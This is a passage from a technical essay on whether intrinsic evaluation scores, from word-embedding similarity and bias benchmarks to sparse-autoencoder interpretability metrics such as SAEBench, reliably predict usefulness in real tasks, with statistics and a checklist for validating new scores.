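The new similarities are X′X′ᵀ = XQΛ²ᵅQᵀXᵀ. With α = 0 they equal XXᵀ, and with α = ½ they equal X(XᵀX)Xᵀ, which is (XXᵀ)². A negative α has the opposite effect. The transformation only stretches some directions relative to others and adds no information.

Adjusting α changed the benchmark results considerably. FastText, a relative of skip-gram that also learns vectors for pieces of words, started with a Spearman correlation of 0.505 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.407 for GloVe. With the best α for each, both reached about 0.515. Word2vec started ahead of GloVe but ended up behind, rising only from 0.442 to 0.478. Artetxe and colleagues chose α on the test data, which inflates the adjusted scores a little, but choosing one number this way is unlikely to explain a gain as large as GloVe's.

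Artetxe and colleagues then tested the transformation with two programs that rate how similar two sentences are. One averaged the word vectors of each sentence and took the cosine of the two averages. The other was a neural network trained for the task. With GloVe and α = ½, the averaging program's correlation with human ratings fell by 0.18, from 0.65, while the network's fell by only 0.04, from 0.75. In theory the network should have lost nothing, because a first layer that would have multiplied X by a matrix V can instead multiply X′ by (QΛᵅ)⁻¹V and get the same result, but training doesn't always find that solution.

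A cosine benchmark is therefore more relevant to programs that use cosines directly, such as a search for the nearest vector, than to those that learn their own weights. QVEC-CCA avoids the problem because it looks for the best weighted sum. This may be one reason it predicted sentiment analysis scores better than the similarity benchmarks did.

### Tasks that need different information

Even word embeddings with a perfect score for meaning would suit some tasks better than others. A part-of-speech tagger works best with embeddings in which "cat" and "man" are close, because both are nouns, while a program that sorts texts by topic needs them apart. Bakarov gives this as the reason results on different downstream tasks don't correlate even with each other. Faruqui and colleagues don't regard that as a defect and, like Schnabel and colleagues, recommend comparing embeddings on the task at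 hand.

In *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) argued that a single similarity score doesn't show which pieces of information a vector holds. To test for one piece at a time, they invented small artificial languages. In one, words of type v occur only between a and b or between b and a, while words of type w also occur between two a's or two b's. They trained six kinds of embedding on 100,000 sentences of this language, then trained a classifier on the vectors to pick out the words that can occur between two identical neighbours.

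Four of the embeddings led to the right answer for every test word. The other two, CBOW and a method based on counts, did no better than chance. The count method could not have succeeded, because it counts left and right neighbours separately, and both types of word have *a* on the left half the time and *b* on the right half the time. With only four test words, the experiment can't show how often such gaps matter in real text. But CBOW had scored best on most of the benchmarks in Schnabel and colleagues' comparison, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an embedding contains a particular piece of information.

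### Tuning on the benchmark

Machine learning developers normally tune a system on one part of their data and reserve the rest for the final test. The ten similarity benchmarks that Faruqui and colleagues list have no such division. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the one with the best WordSim-353 score has tuned the embedding on the test itself. Dividing the benchmarks would be awkward because they contain only 781 word pairs on average, and the smallest has 30. One remedy is to tune on one benchmark and report results on all the others.

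Small benchmarks also make small leads meaningless. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.75 when measured on 353 pairs, and about 0.45 to 0.85 when measured on 30. Two embeddings tested on the same pairs share some of this error, so the usual significance test also accounts for how closely their rankings agree. Researchers consistently left this test out. When one group applied it in 2015, they found that the improvements earlier papers had reported on small benchmarks were not significant. In Chiu and colleagues' experiment, the window of 25 came first on WordSim-353, but its lead of 0.0008 over the window of 20 is too small to justify preferring it.

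Six benchmarks had negative correlations with all three of Chiu and colleagues' tasks. Tuning and noise can explain why a small lead on a benchmark did not lead to better results in a task, but not why these correlations were negative. A more likely explanation is that the benchmarks gave higher scores for a property the tasks didn't require.

### The same problem in other fields

Topic models had a similar problem before word2vec existed. A topic model finds a set of topics in a collection of documents, where each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Researchers usually scored these models by how well they predicted the words of documents kept out of training, but people used the topics to browse and summarize collections. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted three models to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50,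 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model (CTM) was best in five of the six comparisons, as measured by the average rank each model gave to the words that actually occurred.

Chang and colleagues then ran an intruder test like the later one for embeddings. Workers on Mechanical Turk tried to spot a word that didn't belong, mixed in with a topic's five most probable words. They did worst on CTM's topics and usually best on those of an older model, latent Dirichlet allocation. The test may have been a little unfair to CTM, because CTM looks for topics that go together, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic. The test also measures only whether topics are readable, not whether they help anyone find a document.

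Research on disentanglement is closer to today's interpretability tools. A disentangled representation of an image has a separate number for each factor that varies, such as an object's color or position, so changing one factor changes only one number. Researchers expected such representations to be easier to interpret and to let models learn new tasks from fewer examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested this on more than 12,000 models. They trained the models on seven datasets, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starts per setting, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement.

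The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A developer who picked a setting by one measure on one dataset and used it on another would have done at least as well as a random choice 59% of the time. Most of the disentanglement measures need labels for the true factors, which a developer normally doesn't have. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not identify the well-disentangled models.

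To test usefulness, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a high ratio meant fast learning. Higher disentanglement did not reliably go with a higher ratio. Five of the six measures correlated with plain accuracy on some datasets, but weakly or not at all on others. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models may have been properly disentangled, and that they did not test other uses, such as interpretability.

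They also proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about the data and the model. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both follow a standard normal distribution. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A model built on these mixtures can produce the same images as one built on the original factors, so the images are not enough to identify the true pair.

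Probes are usually scored by accuracy, but accurately reading the tense of a sentence from a model's activations does not show that the model uses tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network learned from about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help it. Another learned from the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the first network and 82.9% from the second, where guessing would give 50%.

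Much of the information had come from the ready-made GloVe vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense could help. The program that sorted the sentences by tense made some mistakes, so a few present-tense pairs probably slipped in. A second experiment didn't have this weakness. The task was to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

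High probe accuracy is therefore good evidence that information is present in the activations, but poor evidence that the model relies on it. Presence is enough for someone who only wants to read a property off the activations, but explaining a wrong answer requires knowing what caused it.

### Bias scores, and a case where a cheap score worked

The costliest mistake of this kind may be to think a problem solved because its score has improved. Word embeddings pick up stereotypes from text, and researchers who tried to remove them mostly measured their progress with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For gender and school subjects, one takes each subject word w and computes

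s(w) = (average cosine of w with male words) − (average cosine of w with female words).

The WEAT score is the average s for words like "math" minus the average s for words like "literature", divided by the standard deviation of s. Its inventors wanted to show that embeddings reproduce the associations psychologists find in people. Others later used it to predict whether programs built on an embedding would treat groups differently.

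In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that prediction with hundreds of models. They made English and Spanish word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, either by rebalancing the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They then measured bias in two tasks. For coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, they tested whether a program did better when "he" was the physician and "she" the secretary than the other way round. For hate speech detection, they compared accuracy for messages aimed at different groups.

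Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between bias measured in word embeddings and bias in applications that held across tasks, languages and embeddings. In coreference resolution, they found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec and none for fastText. In hate speech detection, they found no overall correlation in English and some negative correlations in Spanish. They advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

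Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had measured different biases. The standard WEAT word lists cover careers and families, or science and the arts, while the coreference test covers specific jobs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered this as close a match as possible. Katô and Miyao instead took their lists from the coreference test, using its stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and calculated Spearman correlations.

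| Word lists for WEAT | Correlation with gender bias in coreference | Correlation with gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

With matching lists, a score that takes seconds to compute predicted the behavior of a trained program, because the score and the task depended on nearly the same thing. WEAT measures how close a job is to "he" or "she", and the program has to determine which job a "he" or "she" refers to. Matching lists helped little in hate speech detection, where the score and the task are much less closely related, since a message can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

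The experiment also changed the embeddings, not just the lists used for scoring them. When Katô and Miyao scored embeddings with the task's own words, they had already used an expanded version of those words to make the embeddings more or less biased. The strong correlation therefore applies to embeddings whose job stereotypes were deliberately varied, and could be weaker for embeddings that differ in ordinary ways. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. At a WEAT score of zero, the program's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

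A later type of bias score, for language models, depends on the data in the same way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a score that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers computed both from the same dataset. When the score came from a different dataset, the squared correlation was only 0.025.

### Task suites and real-world use

The field's main response was to test models on many tasks. GLUE, released in 2018, averages each model's scores on nine language-understanding tasks, including sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its test answers are private, which makes it harder to tune models to them. MTEB, released in 2022, tests embeddings of whole sentences and documents. It began with 58 datasets covering eight types of task, such as search, clustering and classification, and no embedding method did best on every type.

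Suites like these are clearly better than a single similarity score, because they include tasks that need different information and programs that learn their own weights. But a developer with one task in mind still has to look at the score on the most similar task in the suite rather than the average. A system that does well on a test set may also not do as well for the people who use it.

Few researchers check whether good scores carry over to use. Reiter's *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2025) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and estimated that perhaps 0.1% of its papers measure what a system changes for real users. According to Reiter's blog post about the survey, *Examples of evaluating real-world impact* (2025), two thirds of those papers cover real-world impact only briefly, typically with several pages on test-set scores and a paragraph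 on a live trial.

In a study described in *NLG Evaluation* (2026), language models answered health questions well both when they received a written description of the case and when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explain themselves in a confused way. The simulated patient was a more realistic test than the written description, but it gave the same misleading result.

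*Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025) makes a similar complaint about software for linguists who document languages, and calls for evaluations designed around the needs of the people the software is meant to help. Research on bias has not settled on a single score either. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that intrinsic measures can disagree with each other, and that one can change while a model's behavior in use stays the same.

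### Questions to ask of an interpretability score

Each of the five causes suggests a question about scores for tools such as SAEs.

A tool can score well on a property that the task doesn't need. The automated interpretability score, for example, is high for latents that are easy to describe. A latent that activates on commas may score very well but be no help to someone who wants to know why a model lies. Probe accuracy has a similar limit, since it measures what information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

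Loss recovered also rises when the model does worse with zeros in place of the activation. The SAE in the earlier example raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 and recovered 95%, because zeros raised the loss to 10.0. If zeros had raised it only to 4.0, the score would have been 80%. The SAE adds 0.4 to the loss in both cases, so the percentages can't be compared between layers or models without the losses used to calculate them.

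Some methods that use a tool can correct the difference themselves. A probe trained on an SAE's latents learns its own weight for each one, so it can make up for latents that are too strong or too weak. Steering adds a latent's direction unchanged, so any error in the direction carries over to the model's activations.

A tool's developers should name the task a score is supposed to predict before they quote the score. Evidence that the score predicts success in steering a model does not show that it predicts success in finding the model's faults.

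A tool's lead on a score is weaker evidence if the tool was tuned on that score, or if the lead is no larger than the difference between two training runs. Tuning is especially a concern for reconstruction error and the number of active latents, because developers have spent years designing SAEs to improve them. A fair comparison would train each design several times from different random starts and score it on text not used to choose the settings.

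## Checking that a score is repeatable and valid

Before asking whether a score predicts usefulness, researchers can check whether it stays nearly the same when they repeat the measurement and whether it rises when the tool improves. Noise limits how well a score can predict anything else. If half of the variation in a score is noise, its true correlation with any other measurement can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. But a repeatable score can still be worthless, because it may consistently measure something unrelated to quality.

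### Scoring one autoencoder five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two are versions of sparse probing, which trains a probe on only a few latents and measures how well it recognizes a concept, such as the language of a text. The original version uses five datasets, and a later one, sae-probes, uses 113. A third test, RAVEL, changes latents to edit one fact in a model's answers, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. A fourth is the automated interpretability score.

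The last two tests imitate an application, removing a bias from a classifier. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for instance biographies in which every doctor is male. It switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several professions, switches off the N latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. "Top-50" means N is 50.

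Chanin ran every test five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so the differences between a test's five scores are noise from the test.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
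| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs need, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the gap isn't noise. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. With an exactly known s, the threshold would be 1.96 × s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

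smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s.

For TPP top-50, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083, almost as large as the mean score of 0.094. To count as better than an SAE with that mean score, a second SAE would have to score at least 0.177, nearly twice as much. Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three runs and 1.5s with five, although the paper's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s. Five runs of TPP top-50 on each SAE could therefore detect a gap of about 0.03. The noise also varies up to twofold between SAEs, so a researcher who needs an accurate threshold has to measure s again for the SAEs being compared.

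### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Rerunning a test with a new seed doesn't measure the noise from the random start of an SAE's training. Chanin measured that noise with four close variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations by itself. Each variant had three training runs, scored at nine checkpoints.

For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variation into differences between variants, between runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one trial in 1,000. Only seven of the 34 actual scores exceeded 20%: four basic training measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. With SCR and TPP at their standard top-10 setting,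 the best variant was different in each of the three training runs.

The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a sound test shouldn't separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order in all three sets of runs, so they do differ in that respect, but the difference may not matter for any use. However, a developer who trained each variant once and ran SCR would still have found one that appeared best. Different tests also gave almost unrelated rankings of the variants, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs.

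### Training curves and known answers

To test whether the scores change with quality, Chanin followed those four very different SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved steadily, and most of the test scores rose with it, but SCR and TPP did not. SCR top-10 got worse on two of the SAEs, and at top-50 and above both SCR and TPP got worse on all four, so a developer relying on these scores would have had reason to stop training early.

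A falling curve suggests that the test may be wrong but doesn't prove it, since longer training could improve reconstruction while making an SAE worse at isolating concepts. To settle the question, we need SAEs whose quality is known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity, on artificial activations. Each activation was a sum of a few directions from a list of 16,384. Because these directions are known, we can measure an SAE's true quality by pairing each latent with a direction and averaging the cosines of the pairs.

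Sparse probing scores had Spearman correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with this measure, depending on the task and the number of latents, but they could not separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single directions was over 99% for nearly every SAE, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at top-10 but −0.64 at top-500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at top-10, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

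TPP does not pass both checks at either setting. At top-10, it rose during training but had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. At top-500, it fell during training but had a correlation of 0.60. TPP top-500 also had a correlation of 0.71 when Chanin ran it on directions too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a valid test should have shown none. RAVEL and the automated interpretability score need real text, so their validity has not been tested this way.

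Reconstruction error separated Chanin's close variants well, but it did badly in another test with known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs of four designs with exactly 3,200 latents. The SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

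A test that is closer to practical use is not necessarily sound. SCR and TPP resemble an application more than the other tests in Chanin's audit, but Chanin advises against using either. Each relies on just two datasets and on a probe whose training settings affect the result. When Chanin raised the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Sae-probes, the most reliable test, averages over 113 datasets and uses cross-validation to choose its probes' settings, testing each setting on data held back from training.

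But sae-probes does not test the latents' directions, which make up half of the SAE. Chanin also shuffled an SAE's directions, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score at 0.790. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but it is so noisy that this drop could be chance. Steering depends on the directions, so a high sae-probes score is no evidence that an SAE will be good for steering.

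### Scores for individual latents

In Chanin's repeated runs, the automated interpretability score was an average over 1,000 latents, and it hardly moved. The scores of individual latents are much less stable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four scoring methods:

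- Detection asks a language model which texts activate the latent.
- Fuzzing marks words in a text and asks whether the latent is active on those words.
- Simulation predicts how active the latent is on each token.
- Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that fit the description.

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

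ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent).

A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means the scores are nearly all noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The results for Pythia-160M were as follows.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
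| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Some of the instability between collections of texts could be real, since a latent for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But that can't explain the low values for a new random draw from the same collection. For every method except fuzzing, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, so picking latents for steering by their scores in a single run with these methods is almost random.

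Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the four choices together caused more variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. In simulation scoring on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. They conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure. This warning is fair for papers that use different texts, because the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text. It applies less to a comparison of two SAEs under the same procedure, where much of the noise in individual latents averages out, as it did in Chanin's runs.

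A repeatable score may still disagree with people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intruder test from topic models to 56 latents of a small language model. They looked at five short texts at a time, four that activated a latent and one that didn't, and picked the intruder correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Then they correlated their accuracy on each latent with automatic scores:

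| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model takes the same intruder test | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the texts, without a large language model | 0.48 |

The model that took the intruder test had an advantage because it did exactly the same task as the people. Van der Ben and colleagues judged detection the most stable method and fuzzing unreliable, but fuzzing agreed better with people here. With 56 latents, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.27 to 0.67 for detection, so the order could be reversed in a larger sample. Still, the more repeatable method isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

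A scorer may not need the description to do well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a small model trained to score latents without seeing descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. The model could use clues in how the test items were built. The paper recommends counting a score as evidence about a description only if it is higher than the score of every rule that doesn't use the description.

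### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to check what a score measures is to compute it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned concepts should be low.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. Latents from the random copies often scored about as well as latents from the trained models, particularly at larger model sizes. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

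A further control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find latents that are active on a single word. One such latent responded to "small" and another to "tasks", and both are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents that were active on many different words still had accurate descriptions. In the random copies, latents continued to respond to only one or a few words.

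A high score on a random network therefore means that the average score can't show whether the latents reflect anything the trained model learned. It doesn't mean that the SAE found nothing in the trained model, and Heap and colleagues make no such claim.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values during training. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each latent, stayed random. The table gives the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B.

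| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with directions close to their random start scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

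The baseline that did best overall could still learn a good deal, so it was not very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept it has moved towards, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-entry activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The result for sparse probing is harder to dismiss. The trained SAE scored 0.72, and an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.69. Guessing gives 0.50, so the random SAE had 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. A score of 0.72 is therefore less impressive than it seems when compared only with guessing.

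Later work in other fields has found that some scores pass this kind of control and others fail. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reports that standard SAE scores did not separate a trained particle-physics network from an untrained one. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that an untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one measure, while scores based on matching latents to human-labelled concepts passed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that a measure of the geometry of an SAE's directions dropped to its minimum for a random copy of a language model at all ten layers tested, though the test covered only one pair of models.

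The choice of control also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, calculated each score for a group of comparison networks, some untrained and some trained on other equations. The network being tested passed only if its score exceeded the group's 95th percentile. Shuffling the labels would have been easier but useless, because the concepts vary smoothly in space and time and shuffled labels don't. Every smooth concept would therefore pass.

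### A checklist for a new score

1. Run the score at least five times on the same tool with different seeds, and treat any gap below 3.93 standard deviations as a tie when each tool has one run. If the comparison is between designs, train each design several times too.
2. Compute the score for a random control, and report the gap as well as the score. Use an untrained network to test a claim about what a model has learned, and a random dictionary to test a claim about what an SAE adds.
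3. Find or build a case with a known answer. A perfect tool should get the highest score, and a tool with its directions shuffled should lose points if the intended use depends on them.
4. Plot the score through training, and investigate if it falls while the tool's other measures improve.

The first check takes much less computing time than the last. Chanin's repeated runs took about 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor for four SAEs, while scoring the training checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours.

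## Testing whether a score predicts usefulness

A score can pass all four checks and still be no help in choosing a tool for a particular job. To find out whether it helps, researchers can run a correlation study, as Chiu and colleagues did with nine embeddings. For an interpretability tool, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect many versions of the tool that differ in the settings users choose between, such as an SAE's design and its number of active latents.
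2. Compute the intrinsic score of each version.
3. Use each version for the task, with the same effort each time, and measure the result.
4. Compare the two rankings with a rank correlation.
5. Repeat the comparison within groups that share a design choice.
6. Report a confidence interval for each correlation, and how much performance a user loses when the score picks the wrong version.

The fifth step guards against a third factor that affects both measurements. Suppose SAEs with few active latents are easier to describe and also better for steering. The readability score will then correlate with steering performance across SAEs of varying sparsity, even if it doesn't predict performance among equally sparse ones. In that case, the score would not help a developer who has already chosen a sparsity level.

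### Seven designs and eight measures

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They ran eight tests on the SAEs: loss recovered, the automated interpretability score, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, unlearning and feature absorption. The unlearning test measures whether setting latents to negative values makes a model forget facts about biology but not about other subjects. The feature absorption test checks whether latents fail to activate on some words because more specific latents already cover them. For example, a latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of those words.

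With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth but did best on five of the eight tests in the usual range of sparsity: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-anneal beat Gated on absorption, though Gated reconstructed better. ReLU ranked last but was about as good as the others at unlearning, and with more than 200 active latents it was the best design for probing with a single latent.

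Dictionary size had a similar effect. As Karvonen and colleagues increased it from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most. A developer who looked only at the first two scores would have chosen the largest dictionary for every design.

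Some of this evidence has weakened since 2025 because Chanin has advised against using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka's lead on SCR also didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Its lead on RAVEL is harder to dismiss, because RAVEL gave nearly the same score in each of Chanin's repeated runs. Karvonen and colleagues compared the rankings without calculating correlations, and several of their tests, such as absorption, are diagnostic checks rather than tasks that anyone needs done. SAEBench is therefore good evidence that a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee better results on other measures, but it doesn't show how strongly reconstruction correlates with performance in any one use.

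Scores for SAEs trained on image models disagree too. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that only three pairs of standard measures had correlations beyond ±0.6, and only one of those had the expected sign.

### Ninety autoencoders and one steering task

Wang and colleagues tested whether an SAE's automated interpretability score predicts how useful it is for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs and six levels of sparsity.

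To measure steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE, each with a description such as "cake". They gave the language model ordinary instructions while adding the latent's direction to its activations. A second language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

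steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero, even for a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions cake. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions. The three models' average scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

Kendall's τ_b between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. The 90 SAEs form 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. Ignoring ties, the formula for τ gives

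C − D = 0.298 × 4,005 ≈ 1,193,

where C and D now stand for the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite orders. Since C + D = 4,005, C is about 2,599 and D about 1,406. The SAE with the higher interpretability score was thus the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval for τ_b, 0.159 to 0.419, corresponds to 58% to 71%.

Two thirds of those pairs compare SAEs built for different language models, which no developer has to choose between. Within a single model, the correlations were 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B, so the overall figure is a fair summary, although the interval for Gemma-2-2B includes zero.

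The correlation changed more with sparsity. The last column of the table gives the correlations after Wang and colleagues selected latents that were good for steering.

| Active latents per token | Correlation | 95% interval | Correlation after selecting latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.12 |
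| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.08 |

With 50 active latents, the more readable SAE steered better in about 77% of pairs. At the two densest settings, the correlation was slightly negative, but both intervals include zero, so there may be no relationship at those settings. The top rows matter most in practice because most people use SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents.

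The six correlations average 0.17, little more than half the overall correlation, and the interval for that average also just includes zero. Sparsity itself therefore probably accounts for part of the overall correlation. Among SAEs of the same design, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four designs and −0.20 for the Gated design.

These groups are not as well matched as they should be. Each sparsity group contains five SAE designs for each of three language models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs for different models, although Wang and colleagues say that they held everything fixed except one choice. A cleaner analysis would calculate the correlation among the five SAEs that share a model and a sparsity level, then average over the 18 such groups.

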